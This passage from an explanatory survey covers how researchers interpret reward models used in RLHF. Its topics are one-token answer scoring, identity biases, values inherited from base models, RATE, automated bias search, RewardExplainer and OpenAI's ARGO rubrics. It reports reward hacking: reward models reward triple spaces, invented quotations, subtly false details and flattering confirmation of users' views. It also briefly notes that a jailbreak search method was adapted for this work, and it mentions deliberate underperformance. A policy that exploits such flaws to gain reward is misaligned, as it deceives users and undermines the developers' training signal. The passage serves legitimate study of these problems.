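| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

The probe's ratings matched the true ratings very poorly. Even the best correlation, the only statistically significant one, means the probe ordered a pair of words correctly about 55 per cent of the time. For GPT-Neo-125m, it rated "precious" −0.81, although the true rating was 2.7. Errors were larger for words that the policy rarely wrote, so the policies may never have learned the detailed ratings.

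The signs were much more accurate, and in other tasks, probes that only had to classify feedback as good or bad were right at least 99.8 per cent of the time. But the researchers had supplied the signs when labelling the distances, and a language model can probably distinguish "great" from "awful" before any reward training. Their baseline was a probe with random weights, but running the same procedure on the original model would show more clearly what reward training had added.

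Marks and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which features seemed relevant to positive sentiment, then set those features to zero. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 for one policy and from 1.95 to 1.69 for another, and stayed at 1.43 for the third. The features GPT-4 picked therefore accounted for little of the policies' ability to earn reward.

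## Scoring every possible one-word answer

Researchers can also study a reward model from its scores alone. Limiting answers to a single token makes it possible to score every one, which can't be done for answers to an ordinary question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They appended each token in the vocabulary as the complete answer, recorded the reward model's score, and sorted the results.

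Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's has about 256,000, including word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank space. Scoring each token takes one short run of the model, so it is feasible to score them all. Scoring every two-token answer would take about 16 billion runs for Llama 3 and 65 billion for Gemma 2.

Searching a chat model would take even less computation, because one run gives the probability of every possible next token. But those probabilities mostly reflect how replies tend to begin. When Christian and colleagues tried this with Gemma models, "The" and "A" came near the top of many lists, and the models without chat training also ranked "Pizza" and "Chocolate" highly. The bottom of the lists was mostly meaningless fragments. A chat model is about as unlikely to answer with a hateful word as with a random piece of code, so its probabilities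 are a poor measure of which is worse. A reward model, by contrast, judges each token as a finished answer. Christian and colleagues add that a different prompt might have produced better answers from the chat models.

### Ten reward models compared

They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all of which ranked highly on RewardBench. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. One developer had trained two of the models, one on each base, with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and variants of "love", followed by "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The two models differed even more in their lowest scores, which the Gemma-based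 model gave mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mainly to fragments of code.

In all ten models, most tokens had low scores and a few scored much higher, partly because the question has far more bad answers than good ones. Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are. In eight models, the score changed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones.

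The pattern depended on the question. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, the models also distinguished more finely among negative words than among positive ones, though only five of the ten did so individually. One ranking was not simply the reverse of the other, since "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both questions and many fragments scored badly on both.

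Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be poor at telling harmful answers apart because developers ask people which answer is better, not which is worse. With only two answers, both questions should produce the same label, so this explanation holds only if the wording changes people's choices, which psychologists have found it sometimes does. A simpler explanation is that a reward model distinguishes most finely among answers that suit the question.

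Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which is surprising in a network trained to judge quality. This is partly because positive words are more common in English. Even after adjusting for that, common words scored significantly higher in eight models for the "worst" question, but in only five for "greatest" and two for "best".

### Comparison with human rankings

The website EloEverything asks visitors which of two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) they rank higher. Christian and colleagues took 1.8 million of these choices, made by about 12,500 people, and had the reward models score the same 7,000-plus items as answers to a similar question. Many items are phrases, so this test also covered answers longer than one token.

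Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the human ranking, which means they agreed on roughly 65 per cent of pairs, and 0.55 between two models, or about 78 per cent. Models agreed with people less on the 100 items that people ranked lowest ($\tau = 0.08$) than on the 100 they ranked highest (0.19). People ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it considerably higher.

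| Item | Human rank | Average rank in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Rank 320 is still in the top 5 per cent, so the models score "universe" highly. The other three gaps are very large. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and a differently worded question, so a gap alone doesn't show that the model is wrong.

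### Searching for longer answers

To find extreme answers of several tokens, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers designed to find text that breaks a chatbot's safeguards. It starts with a string of filler, uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score, tries some of them, and repeats. It can also search for the lowest score. Unlike the exhaustive search, it isn't guaranteed to find the most extreme answer.

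They ran it on the small Gemma-based model. The highest-scoring short answers were again about love and life, but formatting affected the scores a lot. "LOVE" alone scored 4.56, while "LOVE" between the double asterisks that mark bold text scored 9.05, an increase of about a third of the range of single-token scores. The highest-scoring longer answers were barely grammatical. One answer to the "worst thing" question ended with "This famous response WINS!" and scored 7.52. The lowest-scoring strings were mostly code.

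### Words for groups of people

Words for minority groups scored very low in several of these searches. "Homosexuals" was the second-lowest of all tokens in the Llama-based model described above, and "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring short answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" questions. Christian and colleagues suspect that safety training lowered these scores by accident because the groups' names appear mostly in hateful answers that people rejected. They can't confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

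Developers should want a model to give a group's name a low score as the worst thing ever, and the name is also an odd answer to the "greatest" question. The scores may therefore reflect a learned aversion to mentioning the group at all, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure. Comparing groups within otherwise identical text is a better way to find out whether a model treats them unequally.

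*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) did this by adding short statements of identity to the start of answers. A Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit scored an answer higher with "I am a woman" at the start than without it 98.8 per cent of the time. Adding the phrase only to the worse answer in each pair reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points. Reward models trained on Reddit data generally scored "I am black" above "I am white", while those trained on Anthropic's hh-rlhf tended to do the opposite.

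Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, changed the prompt instead. A recent Skywork reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt described a white or male person. A constant bonus would cancel out in GRPO, but this one was larger for answers that a language model had written for the white or male version of the prompt, so it could teach a policy to answer different people differently.

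Results for dialect are less consistent. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a rule-based program to translate prompts and answers into African American Language. The accuracy of 17 reward models fell by an average of 4 points, and all 17 scored the translated answers lower than the originals. With pairs of texts written by people, however, 11 of the 17 tended to score the African American Language text higher. Neither test settles how the models treat real answers in the dialect, because awkward translation may explain some of the lower scores in the first, and the texts in the second were mostly tweets scored without a prompt.

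An average can also hide opposite biases. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) asked reward models to choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the ten models in the one-word study, chose the anti-stereotypical sentence 49 per cent of the time overall, which looks neutral. The figure was 57 per cent for race and 60 per cent for religion, but only 42 per cent for occupation and 36 per cent for gender.

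### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that a reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it was built from. Base model accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how closely the ten models' rankings agreed. But these models alone are not enough to establish that the values carry over, because the three that scored highest on RewardBench were all built on Gemma, which makes the effects of base model and quality hard to separate.

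In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore measured values more systematically. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family"). They asked the same ten reward models 27 versions of the "greatest thing" question and 27 of the "worst thing" question, and took the median rank of the words in each category. For the "greatest thing" questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the "worst thing" questions, as they should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

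The underlying language models differed in the same way, both before and after chat training. Comparing only nouns from the dictionary avoided the clutter that had spoiled the earlier lists of probabilities. To compare whole vocabularies, the researchers used a result from the theory of RLHF. If training maximises a reward $r$ with a penalty for drifting from a starting model $\pi_1$, the best possible policy is

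$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\, r(x,y) = \log \pi_2(y \mid x) - \log \pi_1(y \mid x) + \log Z_x$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the difference in log-probability between any two language models can serve as an implicit reward, namely the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

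Very unlikely tokens distort this measure. A token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ in one model and $10^{-9}$ in the other has a log-ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, $p$ and $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The unlikely token now scores almost zero, while a word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. On the original question, "Freedom" scored highest under the reward that would turn a small Gemma chat model into a small Llama one. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

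They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap in values narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same. They also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it.

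That figure does not apply to every reward model. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from the Llama one after 106,000 pairs. The two reward models from the same developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too. All the controlled runs used small models and trained only a low-rank addition to the weights, so training all the weights might need a different amount of data.

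Kumar and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Their base models had different preferences among the identity statements when prompted directly, but reward models trained from them on Reddit data converged on similar preferences, with only about 10,000 examples per forum. The two findings are compatible if preference data override the base model's preferences on topics the data cover directly, such as how a person giving advice introduces themselves, but leave them largely intact on topics the data rarely cover, such as choosing between freedom and love.

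Other evidence is mixed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, across 24 models, those with higher benchmark scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but they found no such link among models with the same base. By contrast, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven reward models with various bases broadly agreed on which social groups' survey answers they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Some of that agreement may come from the method, which turns scores into percentages of support for each option. When a model's scores are close together, the percentages are nearly equal, so they match the groups with the most divided opinions.

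### Whether one-word scores matter

A chatbot's policy usually writes paragraphs, and users rarely ask it to name the greatest thing ever. Many of the strangest scores are also for answers it would never give. Suppose a token in the formula above has a starting probability of one in a billion, and $\beta r$ is 5 points higher for it than for typical answers. Training would make the token about 148 times as likely, but that is still only about one in 7 million, so the policy would probably never write it.

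Christian and colleagues defend using short answers by arguing that an exhaustive search finds the true best and worst answers of a given length and avoids arbitrary choices in sampling text. They add that their results held across all 54 prompts, and that the longer answers found by gradient search showed similar patterns. These replies are only partly convincing, because the 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions, and the gradient search covered one model and produced text as unnatural as the single tokens. The objection applies less to the results on "love" and "freedom", because chat models do give those answers.

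The values a reward model inherits from its base model may not reach the policy trained with it. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) reports that policies kept differences between their own base models throughout training. Policies built on Qwen put more weight on being informative than those built on Llama, whichever feedback data they learned from. But the runs that used a reward model used ArmoRM for both, so the difference must have come from the policies' base models.

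Even a strong preference in a reward model may be much weaker in the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a preference for one kind of response to marked documents, and the trained policy showed only about 17 to 23 per cent of the reward model's bias. Biases about ordinary answers can still do harm. When Demir and colleagues trained a policy with the Skywork reward model, the policy's answers became more helpful overall but differed more according to the race or gender mentioned in the prompt.

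## Describing a reward model's preferences in words

A description such as "this reward model favours confident answers" implies that making an answer more confident, while changing nothing else, should raise its score. This is easy to test when the attribute is a fixed phrase, such as "I am a woman" at the start of an answer, because the rest of the text stays the same. But no fixed phrase makes an answer more helpful or more cheerful, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the answer. The model may also change other things that affect the score.

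### Why one rewrite is not enough

A simpler approach is to compare the average scores of answers with and without the attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain how this can mislead. If the negative film reviews in a test set also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will seem to penalise negativity. What they want to measure is the average treatment effect, a quantity from causal inference:

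$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score, $X$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is an answer with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ is the same answer without it. A dataset contains only one of the two, so Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to write the other and change nothing else, but it also corrected typos. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of the attribute plus that of the corrections.

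Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), switches the attribute and then switches it back. It compares the two rewrites, both of which GPT-4o has tidied, and ignores the original's score. If $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the attribute when $w=1$ and lacks it when $w=0$, the difference for one answer is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

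The average of $\delta$ over all answers estimates the treatment effect.

Reber and colleagues checked the method using an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos to 30 per cent of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. Two of the reviews scored as follows.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
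| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for the review with typos and 0 for the clean one, an average of −1.0. RATE gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. In the full experiment, RATE's estimate likewise stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two became more negative.

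The correction assumes that accidental changes add to or subtract from the score independently of the attribute, and that they are equally likely in both directions of rewriting. Their average effect is then the same in both rewrites and cancels. One of the published samples appears to break the second assumption. GPT-4o made an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative by changing "able to" to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. RATE counts the whole difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the edit also reversed the meaning.

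Some attributes don't apply to every text. For example, when GPT-4o had to switch the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it rewrote the question to ask whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by hand and avoid datasets where they are common.

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison of averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported biases towards length may largely come from poor measurement. For example, in one of their samples, GPT-4o lengthened a sloppily formatted list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and the score rose by 0.040. When GPT-4o shortened the new version, the score fell by only 0.010, so about three quarters of the apparent effect of length came from something else,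 perhaps the cleaner formatting.

"Length" can also mean different things. GPT-4o made that list longer by adding explanations, whereas the padded mathematics solutions that Fein and colleagues used made the same argument in more words. A reward model could favour extra information and penalise padding, so the rewriting instructions are part of the attribute's definition.

### Letting a language model propose the biases

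RATE can test an attribute only after someone has named it. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) has the same limitation, because it edits answers along a list of attributes written in advance and looks for edits that reverse the reward model's preference. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose attributes instead. They call attribute $A$ a bias if adding it raises the score on average but makes the answer worse according to a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5:

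$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_{A=1}) - R(x,y_{A=0})\big] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5$$

where $J(A)$ is how often the judge prefers the version with the attribute, with ties counting as half. The search runs separately for each topic:

1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers to each prompt in order of score and suggests features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward-model biases, so that it won't simply list the well-known ones. After merging similar suggestions, the search keeps 64.
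3. Another language model adds each attribute to existing answers, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the edited answers with the originals.
4. The search keeps the 16 attributes that best combine a high $R(A)$ with a low $J(A)$, and a language model writes four variations on each. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the search has tested 320 attributes over five rounds.

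The remaining candidates are tested on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies. Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They found 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics. In a final test, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words. The search found it in answers to questions about politics, starting from a typo in one of the sampled answers.

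| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, so the search found the spacing preference only because it kept varying ideas that had failed. The preference also appeared in most other topics where users wanted conversational text.

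On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers with an invented quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of a broader preference for subtly false details. Their test confirmed it. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, while the judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6 per cent of the time.

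Preferences can also depend on the topic. Across a broad mix of prompts, the reward model favoured bold text but not lists. For how-to questions, it strongly favoured both.

What counts as a bias depends heavily on the judge. One of the 17 candidate biases was suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider reasonable. To save money, Wang and colleagues also compared each original answer with a single rewrite. They used three rewriting models, which guards against tendencies specific to one model but not against those all three share. The result for triple spaces is fairly reliable because the words in the published examples stay the same. Results for attributes that require new sentences are more likely to be affected by the error that RATE corrects.

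### Planted biases and a flat search

To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model by adding a bonus to answers that opened with a filler such as "Sure" or contained section headings or lists. The judge was a copy of the model that subtracted the same amount, and random noise represented everything else that affects scores. The language model proposed relevant attributes even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, so it may have been suggesting familiar features regardless of the scores. That would make the test less informative about unfamiliar features. Success was most likely when only some sampled answers had the attribute. Each condition had only ten trials, and the test covered the initial suggestions but not the later rounds.

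They also compared the five-round search with one of three rounds and a flat search that tested all 320 attributes at once. Their measure rewards strong biases that differ from one another:

$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\big(1 - \max_{j<i} e_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

The attributes are in order of strength, and $e_i$ is a vector that represents the meaning of description $i$. If two biases have strengths of 2 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.8, the total is $2 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 2.3$. If their similarity is 0.2, the total is 3.2. The five-round search did best and the flat search did worst, but each search ran only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

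Methods that test the same number of attributes can use different amounts of compute. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that methods given the same number of proposals could differ in compute by a factor of 1.9. After the paper adjusted for this and removed solutions that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The tasks included packing circles and scheduling transactions, so the result may not apply to reward models. Repeated variation can still find attributes that few people would have thought of at the start, as in the triple-space case.

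### Training a model to explain individual scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. The explainer reads the prompt and both answers, then writes short descriptions of what the higher-scoring answer did, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". It first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers, then writes several explanations for each of another 4,000 pairs. To test each of these explanations, a separate language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Adding the behaviour should raise the score, and removing it should lower the score.

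Explanations that pass both parts form a set $M^+$, and an equal number that don't form a set $M^-$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(M^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(M^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with its two answers, $\pi$ is the explainer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the explainer from before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how far the explainer can move away from that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with changes in log-probability instead of scores.

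One of the published pairs contains two answers to the equation $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$. The first works through the steps and arrives at 24, and the second just gives 4 with "95%" confidence. Both are wrong, because $v$ is −1, but the reward model scored the first 4.81 and the second 2.39. The explainer attributed the gap to the step-by-step explanation. Adding steps to the second answer raised its score by 1.31, and removing them from the first lowered its score by 3.59, so the explainer's account passed.

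He and colleagues tested three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the share that passed both parts when the explainer had 4 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Attributes from a fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

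Feedback from the reward model improved the explanations in every case, but more than half still failed. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits raised and lowered scores at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass.

Each edit is a single rewrite, but testing both additions and removals gives some protection against a rewriting model that tends to improve whatever it edits, because that tendency makes additions pass more easily and removals less easily. Testing both doesn't help when an edit changes something besides the intended behaviour. For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the explanation was that the better answer replied directly before giving context. The addition put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of an answer that had confused the facts, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. That sentence made the answer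 more accurate as well as more direct, so the result doesn't show how much directness alone raised the score.

### Using explanations to remove biases

He and colleagues looked for biases in pairs where the reward model disagreed with people, and kept the explanations that passed both parts of the test on those pairs. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty.

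GPT-4o then added these biases to the rejected answers in existing preference pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen answer was still better and lacked the bias, which left 775 pairs for this model. They fine-tuned the reward model on these pairs and 775 ordinary ones, and trained a control on 1,550 ordinary pairs. They repeated the process for two other reward models. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy.

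| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
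| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Most of the gain on RewardHackBench came from extra training on ordinary pairs. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the gain in FsfairX and RM-Mistral, while Skywork hardly changed.

### Writing a rubric that imitates the reward model

Separate explanations don't show how a reward model weighs one preference against another. He et al. also summarised RM-Mistral-7B's general preferences from 100 pairs. Their list includes both plain answers without digressions and answers that add background and broader implications. Both preferences could be real, but the list doesn't show which answer the model would score higher when they conflict.

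A rubric, a set of written criteria for grading, can be tested on whole comparisons. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe OpenAI's Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which searches for a rubric that makes a language-model judge agree with a reward model:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),\ P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

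The two probabilities are the reward model's and the judge's estimates of how likely $y_1$ is to be better. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when they match. If the reward model gives 0.8, the divergence is 0.09 when the judge gives 0.6 and 0.53 when the judge gives 0.3.

ARGO uses reinforcement learning for the search. A policy model writes candidate rubrics, the judge, which stays fixed, applies each one to a set of comparisons, and the policy earns more reward for rubrics that agree better with the reward model. After each update, ARGO rewrites the policy's prompt to include lessons from earlier attempts.

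Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for population A ranked relevance and usable content, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described such content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for accepting the user's premise and confidently confirming the user's view. The rubric for population B favoured the exact answer requested, with few extras, and penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

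OpenAI warns that training a policy on population A's preferences could encourage hallucination and flattery. But the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the rubrics don't isolate differences in what people value. In a separate test on web pages, the rubric ranked content and visual layout above working features, and the reward model preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

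On population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's scores reached about 76 per cent accuracy on new comparisons, while rubrics trained directly on people's choices reached about 64 per cent. Sodhi and colleagues think the gap arises because the reward model smooths out inconsistencies in human choices. But they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If that definition applies to both figures, the comparison favours the rubrics trained on its scores.

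### The disagreement that remains

At 76 per cent agreement, the judge and the reward model still disagree on nearly a quarter of comparisons. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the rubric closes only about half the gap between guessing and perfect agreement. Some disagreements may be near ties. If the reward model gives 0.52 and the judge gives 0.48, the divergence is only 0.003, but the pair still counts as an error. Others could come from preferences missing from the rubric, criteria that the judge misapplies, or the use of one rubric for very different tasks, a limitation Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge. The agreement rate doesn't separate these causes.

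Some of the 76 per cent may also come from the judge's own standards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a language model to extract principles from human preference data. On ordinary preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well without the principles as with them. But when the researchers reversed all the labels, the principles raised agreement with the reversed labels from 34 to 61 per cent on the full dataset. Running ARGO's judge with no rubric would show how much of its agreement the rubric explains.

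A rubric's meaning also depends on who applies it and how. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave whole lists of principles to a language-model judge, then compared its choices with a majority vote of the separate principles in each list. The two methods chose the same answer only 73 per cent of the time. Different language models agreed 73 per cent of the time on which answer a principle favoured, compared with 81 per cent for repeated judgements by the same model. Lists with quite different content could predict preferences equally well, so a rubric that predicts well isn't necessarily the only good description.

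ARGO's early rubrics for population B had explicit rules, such as a cap on the total score for an answer with invented citations. Later versions were more accurate, but they dropped most of these rules and left the judge to combine the criteria, so they were less explicit about how to settle conflicts between them. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing a rubric would change a trained policy as intended.

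### What each method can miss

The most obvious gap in these methods is that they can miss attributes nobody proposes. RATE relies entirely on the analyst to propose attributes. The automated search starts from sampled answers, and RewardExplainer and ARGO rely on differences between existing answers. The preference for triple spaces could go undetected even with perfect agreement on ARGO's comparisons, because ordinary answers don't contain triple spaces.

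Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid naming attributes by using the reward model to guide the writing. To find good answers that score badly, they start with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, they consider its $k$ most likely next tokens and choose

$$\arg\min_{v}\ \big[r(x, y_{<i}, v) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i})\big]$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\alpha$ sets how much weight fluency gets. A similar procedure finds bad answers that score well. The method exposed a weakness to multilingual text in Qwen models that prompting with known attributes could have overlooked. But it produces examples, so someone still has to work out what they have in common, and that description needs its own test.

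Other preferences may be hard to put into words. Fein and colleagues found a preference for one Qwen model's style that no single concept direction captured, and a short description would probably miss much of it too. Written criteria can also cover things a grader can't see. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turned Anthropic's written principles for Claude into a rubric but left out deliberate underperformance, because a grader can't detect it from a single answer without knowing what the model is able to do.

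The last problem is that an explanation can predict a preference without identifying what caused it. After DPO, RewardExplainer's explanations for FsfairX let a judge who saw only an explanation pick the higher-scoring answer 91.6 per cent of the time, but only 48.4 per cent of those explanations passed the two-way test. ARGO is more prone to this error because it selects rubrics by agreement alone. If confident answers in its data also tended to be longer, a rubric that rewarded confidence could agree well with a reward model that responded only to length. Rewriting answers to change one criterion at a time, with RATE's correction, would show which parts of the rubric affect the score.

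## From a flaw in the reward to the behaviour of the trained policy

An accurate description of a reward model's preferences is not enough to predict how a policy trained on it will behave. The effect of a flaw depends largely on what the policy already tends to write and how far training lets it move away from that, so a small flaw can come to dominate the policy's answers while a large one may never affect them.

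### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF with a drift penalty maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the best policy:

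$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Christian and colleagues used the same formula to compare language models, but their $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ here.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a careful one, a confident one with a minor mistake, and a vague one. The designers would score them 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The reward model gives the same scores, except that it gives the confident answer 1.2.

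| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Careful | Confident | Vague | Average score from the reward model | Average score from the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 72.1% | 14.7% | 13.3% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
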